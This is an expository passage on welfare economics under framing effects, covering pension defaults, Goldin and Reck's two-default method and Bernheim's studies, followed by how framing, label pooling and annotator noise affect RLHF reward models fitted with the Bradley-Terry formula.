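P* is far from empty in either case. Suppose a student picked plans at random. Whichever plan she took from a pair, P* would rank that pair only if she then avoided the other plan on two menus of three and one menu of four. The probability of this is 2/3 × 2/3 × 3/4, so on average only a third of her pairs would stay ranked. The real students averaged 80 per cent, even though these were the inconsistent ones. About half of them were missing just one of the 12 comparisons, although 9 per cent had six or fewer.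 Adding the 48 students without cycles raises the average to about 89 per cent.

P* had cycles for 19 per cent of the shoppers. This can happen because the proof that P* has no cycles requires a choice from every menu, and a shopper faces only some of the possible budgets. The transitive core had no cycles for any shopper, so an economist who uses it gives up a few comparisons but is less likely to get cycles.

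### Consistency in a single frame

Bouacida and Martin admitted every choice in their data, because excluding some could only have made P* rank more pairs. The menu of payment plans, or the shopper's budget and the prices, changed from one choice to the next, but they did not deliberately vary the frame. Since adding frames can only remove comparisons, 80 per cent is the most that P* could rank for these 54 students in a larger domain, and the data don't establish a minimum.

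A student might always choose the plan at the top of the list. P* would rank all her plans if she always saw them in the same order, but none of them if an experimenter also showed her the menus in reverse order.

The shoppers must have encountered many frames over the ten years, such as shelf displays and advertisements. The analysis can't separate the effects of these frames from changes in the shoppers' tastes, and no shopper faced the same budget under different frames.

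The 99.2 per cent figure also partly reflects how budgets work. A shopper's choices of two bundles can conflict only if she could have afforded each bundle when she bought the other. Suppose prices stay the same and she spends $60 on one occasion and $40 on another. She could have bought the $40 bundle when she spent $60, but she could not have bought the $60 bundle with $40, so P* ranks the $60 bundle higher whatever they contain. Many of the comparisons that survive in the grocery data may be of this kind.

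### Pension defaults in several frames

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011) consider several frames in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*. A 401(k) plan is an American pension to which employees contribute part of their pay, often matched by the employer up to a limit. The paper uses records from three companies that had changed the default contribution rate.

They first tried to explain the records by the effort of leaving the default. About 40 per cent of workers act as if leaving costs them nothing. The rest, at earnings of $40,000 a year, act as if it costs more than $3,200 on average. Since hardly anyone would give up thousands of dollars to avoid filling in a form, they considered four psychological explanations, each of which implies that workers would choose differently in other frames.

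| Why workers keep the default | Frames admitted | With every frame admitted | After excluding frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience they foresee | Deciding in advance or on the spot | Little ambiguity | A single figure if only advance decisions count |
| Impatience they don't foresee | The same, with their future behaviour spelled out or left vague | From almost no loss to roughly the full loss | Almost a single figure if their future behaviour must be spelled out |
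| Inattention | Attentive or inattentive, with either option as the status quo | Large ambiguity about the size of the loss, little about which default is best | A single figure if only attentive choices count |
| Anchoring | Any possible contribution rate as the anchor | Substantial ambiguity | The default hardly matters to workers if only a neutral frame counts |

The loss in the table is how much worse off a worker is under a default than if she had received her ideal contribution rate without any trouble. Each frame gives a monetary figure for this loss.

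It may seem odd that foreseen impatience causes so little ambiguity. In Bernheim and colleagues' version, workers deciding in advance give the trouble of leaving only 1 per cent of the weight that they give it on the spot. An invented example shows why this matters less than one would expect. Suppose each of 100 workers would gain $500 from a better contribution rate. Forty act on the spot as if leaving the default costs $50, and sixty as if it costs $3,000. The forty leave and the sixty stay. If the apparent cost counts in full, the average loss is

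(60 × 500 + 40 × 50) / 100 = $320.

If only 1 per cent of the cost counts, the average loss is about $300. The cost of leaving differs enormously between frames, but the workers with the largest apparent costs never incur them.

The ambiguity returns if the employer lets workers commit in advance to leaving the default. All 100 would commit, because in advance they treat a $3,000 cost as only $30. Their average loss would then be about $18 judged in the advance frame and $1,820 judged in the other, so whether the opportunity helped depends on the frame. Bernheim and colleagues point out that such opportunities make the welfare effects of defaults much more ambiguous for workers who foresee their impatience, although economists who trust advance decisions usually recommend offering them.

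Workers who don't foresee their impatience expect to change their contribution rate very soon, so almost any default looks harmless to them. Admitting every frame therefore makes the range about as wide as the loss itself. The range is narrow for a default that suits most workers, but it can be wide for a bad one. If the employer matches contributions generously, a default of zero can cost workers 2 per cent or more of their earnings compared with the best default.

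Under inattention, changing the frame raises or lowers the figures for all defaults by about the same large amount, so the comparison between them barely changes. Under all three explanations, the best default tends to be the highest rate that the employer matches. Without matching, it tends to be near the middle of the rates workers want.

Anchoring is different because the default changes which contribution rate a worker favours. When Bernheim and colleagues count choices made under every anchor, they find welfare analysis "only modestly informative". They get a clear answer by counting only choices made without an anchor, for instance when workers have to pick a rate before starting the job. By that standard, the default hardly affects workers' total welfare, but higher defaults cost employers and the government money, so the best default is zero.

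The data favour the anchoring explanation, which fits the records slightly better than opt-out costs alone and implies a believable average cost of $54 for leaving the default. Foreseen impatience could explain the same records only if workers discounted everything in the future to 1 per cent of its value, and unforeseen impatience only if they believed for months that they were about to act. Bernheim and colleagues doubt both. When Bernheim summarised the study in 2016, he highlighted the surprisingly small range of ambiguity, but that result does not hold under anchoring, the explanation he and his co-authors find most plausible.

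The ranges for impatience and inattention also come largely from models, since nobody observed these workers deciding in advance, or with their attention drawn to the choice. The records can't separate the real cost of leaving from the weight that workers give it, so Bernheim and colleagues assumed that the real cost averages 1 per cent of the apparent cost. They also admitted the frames for only one explanation at a time, and they accept that a wider domain would produce more ambiguity.

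### What two defaults reveal

Economists can learn something about frames without modelling how people think, even if each person chooses only once. Goldin and Reck consider a choice between two options, x and y, where some people find x set as the default and others find y. They make four assumptions:

1. Which option is better for a person does not depend on the default.
2. The default a person faces is unrelated to what she would choose under either default, as when a researcher assigns defaults at random.
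3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
4. Making an option the default never puts anyone off it.

Let a be the share of people who choose x when y is the default, and b the share who choose x when x is the default. By the fourth assumption, anyone who chooses x against the default would also choose it if it were the default. By the second, the people who faced each default are representative of everyone. So a share a of the whole group would always choose x, and a share 1 − b would always choose y. The remaining b − a follow the default. Among the consistent choosers, the share who always choose x is

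a / (a + 1 − b).

The third assumption allows the economist to treat this as the share who prefer x.

Goldin and Reck imagine an internet company that wants permission to use its customers' data. When customers have to opt in, 40 per cent give permission, and when they have to opt out, 65 per cent do. Out of 100 customers, therefore, 40 always give permission, 35 always refuse, and 25 follow the default. Of the 75 who choose consistently, 40, or about 53 per cent, prefer to give permission. If the domain contains both defaults, P* ranks the two options for these 75 customers but not for the other 25.

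The fourth assumption fails if some people defy defaults. Suppose 10 of the 100 customers always do the opposite of the default. The economist counts them among the 40 who give permission when they have to opt in, and among the 35 who refuse when they have to opt out. Only 30 customers always give permission and 25 always refuse, so the correct share is 30 out of 55, or about 55 per cent. Defiers add equally to both groups, which pulls the estimate towards a half. An economist who drops the fourth assumption therefore knows only that the share is 53 per cent or more.

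The third assumption is harder to check. An impatient employee might refuse to join a pension plan whichever option is the default, and regret it later. P* would rank staying out above joining, and comparing the two defaults would not reveal any problem.

### Consistent choosers and everyone else

The people who follow the default may want something different from those who don't. Suppose 50 employees would gain $600 by joining a pension plan, another 50 would gain $100 by staying out, and everyone acts as if leaving the default costs $300. The 50 who want to join do so under either default. The other 50 follow the default, because $100 is too little to make them leave it. So every consistent chooser prefers to join, although only half of all employees do. Education and experience could have a similar effect if they influence both what people want and how easily a default sways them.

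Goldin and Reck suggest studying this with a change, such as more time to decide, that makes people less likely to follow the default but doesn't alter what they want. Suppose extra time changes the shares who give permission to the internet company under the two defaults from 40 and 65 per cent to 45 and 50 per cent. Then, of every 100 customers, 45 give permission under both defaults and 50 refuse under both. If the extra time made nobody less consistent, it turned 20 followers into consistent choosers, 5 of whom give permission and 15 of whom refuse. So 25 per cent of those 20 want to give permission, compared with 53 per cent of the customers who were consistent all along.

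Goldin and Reck apply their method to data from an American company that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had studied. In April 1998, the company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Participation was 49.1 per cent under the old rule and 85.9 per cent under the new one. The company did not assign the rules at random, but the employees it hired before and after the change were similar.

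On the four assumptions, 49.1 per cent of employees would always join, 14.1 per cent would never join, and 36.8 per cent follow the default. P* therefore ranks joining against staying out for 63.2 per cent of employees, and 77.7 per cent of these prefer to join. Any conclusion about the rest requires a further assumption:

| Further assumption | Followers who prefer to join | All employees who prefer to join |
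|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Followers are no keener to join than consistent choosers | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| Followers want the same as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Among otherwise similar employees, those with less at stake follow the default | 56.1% | 69.2% |
| Followers want the same as consistent choosers in general | 77.7% | 77.7% |

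The assumption in the last row is the simplest, but there is evidence against it. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer joining than the lower earners. Groups that follow the default more often therefore seem less keen on the plan.

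There is some evidence that many of the employees who consistently refused to join had a sensible reason. Employees could keep the employer's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and the groups most likely to leave before then were also the least likely to prefer joining. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that young and badly paid employees might instead have refused because they are more impatient.

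### Different defaults, different followers

People who choose consistently under one pair of frames may not do so under another. De Bresser and Knoef (2025), in *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, ran a randomised survey experiment in the Netherlands. Respondents could leave their pension contributions as they were, suspend them or double them, for one, three or five years. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share who chose it by 22 percentage points, and a default of doubling contributions had an effect of similar size. But the suspension default mainly affected people with low incomes and large pension entitlements, while the doubling default affected patient people, people who don't procrastinate and, especially, impulsive people.

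Suppose each of two defaults changes the choices of 22 people out of 100. The number who would choose the same thing in every frame is 78 if both defaults sway the same people, but only 56 if they sway entirely different people. An economist who studied only one default would find 78 consistent choosers and could not tell how many of them the other default would sway.

Following a default is also weak evidence that it suits a person. Netspar's *The Effects of Nudging on Pension Savings Decisions*, a summary of an earlier Dutch study, reports that people whom a default may not suit choose it as often as others do.

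Defaults don't always leave so many people without a ranking, even when they change behaviour a lot. In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter studied automatic enrolment for low-income employees in Germany's public pension system. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 23 percentage points, so on Goldin and Reck's assumptions P* ranks the two options for the other 77 per cent, the consistent choosers. More than half of all the employees opted out when enrolled automatically, so at least 65 per cent of the consistent choosers prefer to stay out, whereas most of those at the American company preferred to join.

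The German default had a stronger effect on people who didn't know whether they were enrolled. This is a reason to exclude some choices by people who followed the default as uninformed. P* could then rank the options for more than 77 per cent of people.

All of these studies compare different people under different defaults. A more direct test would ask the same person to value the same thing in many frames and count how many of her comparisons still held as frames were added. She might remember her earlier answers and try to be consistent, so the experimenter would have to space out the questions or vary their order between people.

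### Which comparisons are missing

How useful P* is depends on which comparisons it loses, as well as how many. Bouacida and Martin imagine two consumers choosing among A, B1 and B2, who both switch between B1 and B2 when the frame changes. The first always chooses A over either of the others, and the second always chooses either of the others over A. P* ranks two of the three pairs for each consumer. For the first consumer, A is the only unimprovable option, so a planner can choose for her without comparing B1 and B2. For the second, B1 and B2 are both unimprovable, so the planner needs the comparison that P* has lost.

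Among the students, the number of conflicting pairs and the quality of the options in them together explain 99 per cent of the variation in how precise P* was. Bouacida and Martin measure an option's quality by how often it is revealed preferred to others rather than the reverse. Among the shoppers, those two factors and the number of pairs with any evidence together explain 65 per cent of the variation.

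P* therefore tends to remain informative when one option is clearly better than the rest, because frames then mostly change choices among the worse options, which nobody needs to recommend. It can also remain informative when frames imply different values for something that has little effect on the outcome, such as the cost of leaving a default for workers who never leave it.

Choices identify much less of a ranking when a frame changes which of the leading options a person chooses. Anchors may do this to contribution rates, since a worker might favour 3 per cent under one default and 6 per cent under another. If there are only two options and the frame changes the choice between them, no ranking is left. This is true for the 36.8 per cent of employees at the American company who joined the pension plan or stayed out according to the default.

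## Whether a privileged frame would settle what a reward model should learn

When a person's choice between two options depends on the frame, P* leaves the pair unranked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI systems, also uses people's choices. Annotators compare pairs of responses that a language model has written to the same request, or prompt. Engineers use these comparisons to build a reward model, a program that scores any response. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Because each score is a single number, the reward model ranks almost any two responses, even if the annotators' choices between them changed with the frame.

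### Fitting rewards to choices

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) and r(y) are the rewards of two responses, an annotator chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88 per cent of the time. An engineer can also work backwards. If annotators choose x a share p of the time, the difference in reward is

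r(x) − r(y) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

With many responses, there may be no set of rewards that matches every observed percentage. The engineer then looks for the rewards that make the whole set of observed choices most probable. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) writes this as minimising a loss, to which each choice adds −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave that choice. A choice given 80 per cent adds 0.22, and one given 20 per cent adds 1.61. The rewards usually come from a neural network that takes the text as input, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

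The formula does not include the frame. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that the usual procedure treats rewards inferred under different framings as interchangeable, so engineers see no need to collect more than one judgement of each pair. Teachers of the method know this is a simplification. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists dependence on framing among the reasons real preferences don't meet the conditions that would justify a single score.

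### Pooling labels from two frames

Suppose annotators choose x over y 80 per cent of the time in frame f and 30 per cent of the time in frame g. An engineer puts all the recorded choices, or labels, into one dataset. The reward difference she gets depends on how many labels came from each frame:

| Share of labels from g | x chosen overall | r(x) − r(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 65% | 0.62 |
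| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 |

For the same annotators and responses, the reward model favours x when the labels are mixed equally, but favours y once more than 60 per cent of them come from g.

Collecting more labels doesn't help. With 10,000 labels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.02, so a company that collected half its labels in g would be confident that x is better, and one that collected 70 per cent in g would be just as confident that y is better.

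Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Engineers usually penalise the language model for moving away from what it did before. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise multiplies the odds of writing x rather than y by

e^((r(x) − r(y)) / β).

Suppose the model was equally likely to write either response, and β is 0.1. A difference of 0.20 multiplies the odds by 7.4, so when the model writes one of the two, it writes x 88 per cent of the time. A difference of −0.20 reduces this to 12 per cent.

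Pooling counts how often each frame occurs, so whoever schedules the annotators' work can change the answer. The engineer could instead record the frame and have the reward model learn a separate score, r(x, f), for each one. That would make the conflict visible, but she would still have to decide which score the language model should maximise.

### How much presentation changes annotators' choices

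The figures of 80 and 30 per cent are invented, and real frames may have smaller effects. Measuring those effects requires knowing how often annotators change their minds when the frame stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Leaving ties aside, people who pick their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time would be expected to repeat their choices at this rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the second session had used a new frame, a careless researcher might have attributed all the changes to it.

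This baseline matters for interpreting a recent result. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate pairs of responses to 100 prompts. About half read the responses, and the others heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. Each response got about nine ratings in each form. Readers and listeners favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as chance would produce.

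Some of this disagreement must be noise, because two groups of nine readers would also disagree about close pairs, and agreement rose when Broukhim and colleagues counted only pairs with a clearer winner. But they also found that the effect of listening on people's preferences varied between prompts more than chance is likely to explain. On average, listening favoured neither response, so an engineer couldn't correct for it by adding the same amount to every comparison.

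The same experiment found that people rated the second response slightly higher, whether reading or listening. Longer responses also got higher ratings, especially from readers. Other studies have found no order effects. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated how important various qualities of a response were to them, and the order of the list shifted their answers by at most 1.4 points, with no significant effect overall. People may be less sensitive to order when rating a familiar quality than when comparing two long texts.

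Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the wording of the question. Participants compared routes in a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its goal. The researchers taught everyone these rewards beforehand, so differences in taste could not explain different answers. Nine people answered each version:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
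- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes made people more likely to favour the route that had scored more points so far, though the effect was small but statistically significant. The question about decision-making moved answers towards the route with fewer wasted opportunities, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random tunnels and ten people per question, a question worded to encourage one way of comparing routes significantly encouraged another.

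The wording also affected the rewards that the researchers inferred. Rewards fitted on the assumption that people compared routes in a particular way led to near-optimal play more often when the question had encouraged that way of comparing them than when the question was plain. With so few participants, the size of these effects is uncertain, but their direction is informative because the right rewards were known.

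The wording of what people judge may also affect their judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful various prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. An annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 cases, and by no more than 15 points in 70.8 per cent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

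A reader could see some difference between those two requests. Also, no one in this dataset rated an identical prompt twice, so ordinary inconsistency may account for part of the 16.7 per cent. In another dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Dropping the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings too permissive. But someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale could produce some of this pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

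The answer format is also part of the frame. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality either by comparing pairs or by scoring one item at a time. Their rankings correlated more strongly with the group's when they came from comparisons (0.78 to 0.92) than from scores (0.71 to 0.87). Annotators also used the five-point scale very differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 and the share of 1s and 5s from 10 to 81 per cent. Comparisons therefore produce more agreement, but that alone doesn't show that they are better judgements.

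Replacing annotators with language models would not avoid these problems. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models simulating human raters favoured particular positions on the screen much more strongly than people did. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), changes to the task's setup altered models' labels 1.4 times as much as people's on one task and 1.9 times on another. The effects on people didn't predict the effects on models, so an engineer couldn't use one to correct the other.

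Annotators may not notice when a recorded label differs from their choice. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one, and people failed to object in 91 per cent of them. This suggests that asking annotators to explain their labels is a poor way to check those labels. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since people can choose for a good reason and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose.

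Wu also reversed some of the labels in a standard dataset and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10 per cent at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reversing the closest 30 per cent of pairs changed the smaller model's preference in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent when the clearest 30 per cent were reversed. Frames tend to reverse close choices, so the errors they cause are probably more harmful than the same number of random ones.

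### What a privileged frame would leave open

Suppose the engineer has good evidence that annotators misread the responses in g but not in f. She treats f as privileged and drops the labels from g. The reward difference is now 1.39, however many labels she had collected in g, and the conflict between the frames is gone.

Companies already do something similar. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) observe in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that raters receive instructions in advance about how to interpret "good" behaviour. These instructions make the labels more uniform, but they are not evidence that the choices raters make under them are the right ones to follow.

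Even perfect data from f would not determine a unique reward function. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between their rewards, and so the predicted choices, unchanged. This doesn't affect which response is best, but it matters if the engineer wants the language model to hand a question to a human expert whenever its best response is poor, because comparisons between responses don't establish whether any of them is good enough.

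*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studied such ambiguities for several kinds of data, including comparisons between sequences of actions. It showed that many reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well, and that the consequences depend on what the engineer uses the reward for.

In the vehicle game, suppose every route from the start to the goal crosses a bridge exactly once, and annotators compare only complete routes. A reward of 50 at the goal then adds as much to each route as a reward of 20 at the bridge plus 30 at the goal, so no comparison can distinguish the two reward functions. The same routes are also optimal under both. But if a landslide later blocks the road beyond the bridge, the second function still sends the vehicle to the bridge for 20 points, while the first gives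 no reward for going there. Like the economist with several candidate rankings, the engineer has an identified set, and training picks one member of it.

The size of each reward also depends on the assumed noise. Suppose she can release only one of two improvements to the language model. In frame f, 80 per cent of annotators prefer the improved coding answers, and 70 per cent prefer the improved medical answers. If annotators' choices are equally noisy in both areas, the gains are 1.39 and 0.85, so the coding improvement is worth more. If their choices are twice as noisy on medical questions because those questions are harder, the medical gain doubles to 1.69 and exceeds the coding gain.

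Choices can rule out some assumptions about noise. If x beats y 80 per cent of the time and y beats z 80 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that x will beat z 94 per cent of the time. If annotators instead pick the worse response a fifth of the time, however large the difference is, x will beat z only 80 per cent of the time. But a formula based on the normal distribution predicts 95 per cent, and it would take a great many labels to distinguish that from 94 per cent.

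A trusted frame doesn't make people agree with each other either. Suppose that in f, 60 annotators rank three responses x, y, z and the other 40 rank them y, z, x, with no noise at all. Each annotator compares every pair:

| Response | Share of comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| y | 70% | 1.55 |
| x | 60% | 1.24 |
| z | 20% | 0 |

The reward model ranks y above x, although 60 of the 100 annotators chose x over y. If nobody had compared anything with z, the model would have ranked x first. The engineer's choice of which pairs to show can therefore decide the result, just as the mix of frames did.

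*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) attributes results like this to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model as input. This includes who the annotator is and any frame the engineer didn't record. The paper proves that standard preference learning combines judgements across hidden contexts by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat the others. Privileging f removes the frame from the hidden context but leaves the annotators' different tastes in it.

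Their remedy is to have the model estimate a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range is a sign that a single score may be hiding a disagreement, and the engineer can then favour responses that few people would find bad. In the example, a cautious engineer might choose y because nobody ranks it last. Whether to be cautious in this way or to follow the majority is a question about fairness between people, and no choice of frame settles it.

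Comparisons also omit how strongly people feel. The 60 who prefer x to y might barely care, while the 40 who prefer y might care a great deal. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for collecting this information, for instance by asking what people would pay, and reports that models trained on it received better ratings. But anchors change what people say they would pay, so the engineer would also need a reason to trust the frame for those questions.

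Finally, annotators can judge only a tiny fraction of possible responses in any frame, and the reward model has to predict the rest. They may be able to judge fewer in a better frame. If f gives an expert an hour to check each response, the company might afford a thousand labels in f but a million in g. Annotators may also find some pairs too close to judge reliably. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs for which annotators had called one response "much better", because annotators changed their minds too often about the other pairs.

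Bad guesses are dangerous because training favours responses that score highly. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and let reward models pick the best from increasing numbers of them. As the number grew, a reward model trained with half its labels reversed gave its picks higher scores, but a model trained on the original labels rated those picks no better than random ones. The first model had learned to some extent to favour longer responses. Its errors came from bad labels, but a reward model trained on perfect labels could make similar errors about responses unlike any that annotators had judged.

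### Separating reward from irrationality

The engineer trusted f because she had evidence about what annotators misread, which she couldn't have learned from their choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour, such as one that produces it whatever the reward.

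The Bradley–Terry formula gives a simple example. Let b measure how reliably a person picks the better response:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(r(x) − r(y)))).

If she chooses x over y 80 per cent of the time, b could be 1, with x better by 1.39. But b could also be −1, with y better by 1.39, in which case she usually picks the worse response. The two explanations predict the same choices between every pair of responses, as long as the second flips the sign of every reward.

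Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to reject the second explanation, even if it seems far-fetched or complicated. A perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing exactly what the person does is about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be. So is a planner that always minimises reward, combined with the negative of that reward. A correct account of her desires and biases is probably more complicated than either, since it contains information that her behaviour doesn't. Benkert and Netzer's economist, who could not choose between two models of behaviour, faced a special case of this problem.

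Privileging frame f means assuming, about the planner, that people in f choose the better response more often than not. This rules out negative values of b in f, which settles whether x or y is better. It also lets the engineer measure the distortion in g. If f is right, x is better by 1.39 and g pushes people away from x by 2.23. If g is right, the same labels imply that y is better by 0.85 and f pushes people towards x by 2.23.

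She might then use the distortion to correct labels that exist only in g. Suppose annotators in g choose a response v over w 40 per cent of the time, which implies a difference of −0.41. If g biases choices against v as strongly as it did against x, then v is really better by 1.83. This assumes that the distortion is the same for both pairs. The experiment with readers and listeners suggests that this assumption can fail, since the effect of listening varied from prompt to prompt.

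Later work proposes practical ways to handle biased annotators. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests either avoiding situations in which people are badly biased or modelling their biases and correcting for them, and calls it "ambitious" to learn such a model from data. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead weights each label according to how rational the annotator probably was when making it. In the example where 70 per cent of labels come from g, halving their weight would change the reward difference from −0.20 to 0.12. But the engineer has to know that g is the frame in which people reason badly, because halving the weight of f's labels instead would change the difference to −0.45.

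Experimenters can avoid the problem by telling people what to aim for. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), participants saw how many points each colour of tile was worth before comparing paths and demonstrating their own. The researchers knew the reward, so they could tell which choices were errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same method. Applying the measured error rates elsewhere requires assuming that participants really did aim for the points, and that they make similar errors when they judge a medical answer or a political joke, where nobody can tell them the correct reward.

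### One frame for every question

A frame can be suitable for one question but not for another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may still be a bad decision. Asking people about outcomes elicits the first fact, while asking about decision-making elicits the second. An engineer who discarded either set of answers as distorted would lose true information, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both.

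*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that the wording of a question can also imply a different role for the annotator. If she is asked which response best fits company policy, she is standing in for the designers, who can overrule her when she gets their policy wrong. If she is asked whether most people would find a response offensive, she is providing evidence, and the designers should choose annotators who are likely to know or who represent the public. If she is asked whether the system should be able to produce the response at all, she may be exercising some authority on the public's behalf, which requires that the annotators be a representative group and that the company agree to be bound by their judgment.

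An annotator could consistently say that most people would find a joke offensive and that the system should still be able to tell it. These are judgments about two different things, whereas a change of frame has to leave the thing chosen the same, so privileging one wording would be the wrong remedy. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions, each with its own annotators, instructions and way of combining answers.

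People who use a spoken assistant will hear its responses, whoever chooses them, so Bernheim and Rangel's delegation test also makes the voice part of the option rather than the frame. The obvious guide is then listeners' judgements for a spoken assistant and readers' judgements for a written one. The 53 per cent agreement between the two groups is a reason to build two reward models rather than to decide which group was right.

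Even whether to ask annotators for the better response or the worse one may depend on the purpose. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) cites research in which people chose between two holidays. They tended to pick the same holiday when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel, because it had both more good features and more bad ones. The paper suggests that by asking only which response is better, companies may train reward models that are less sensitive to differences among bad responses. This is a conjecture about annotators, but it gives a company a reason to try asking for the worse response if it aims to prevent harm.

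With a separate frame for each question, the engineer gets several scores for every response and has to combine them. Suppose x is more helpful than y by 1.2 and more harmful by 0.8. If she weights the scores equally, x is better by 0.4, but if she counts harm twice, y is better by 0.4. The frames she trusts for judging helpfulness and harm don't determine how much weight to give helpfulness relative to harm. She could ask annotators which response is better overall, but she would need a reason to trust the frame in which they answered.
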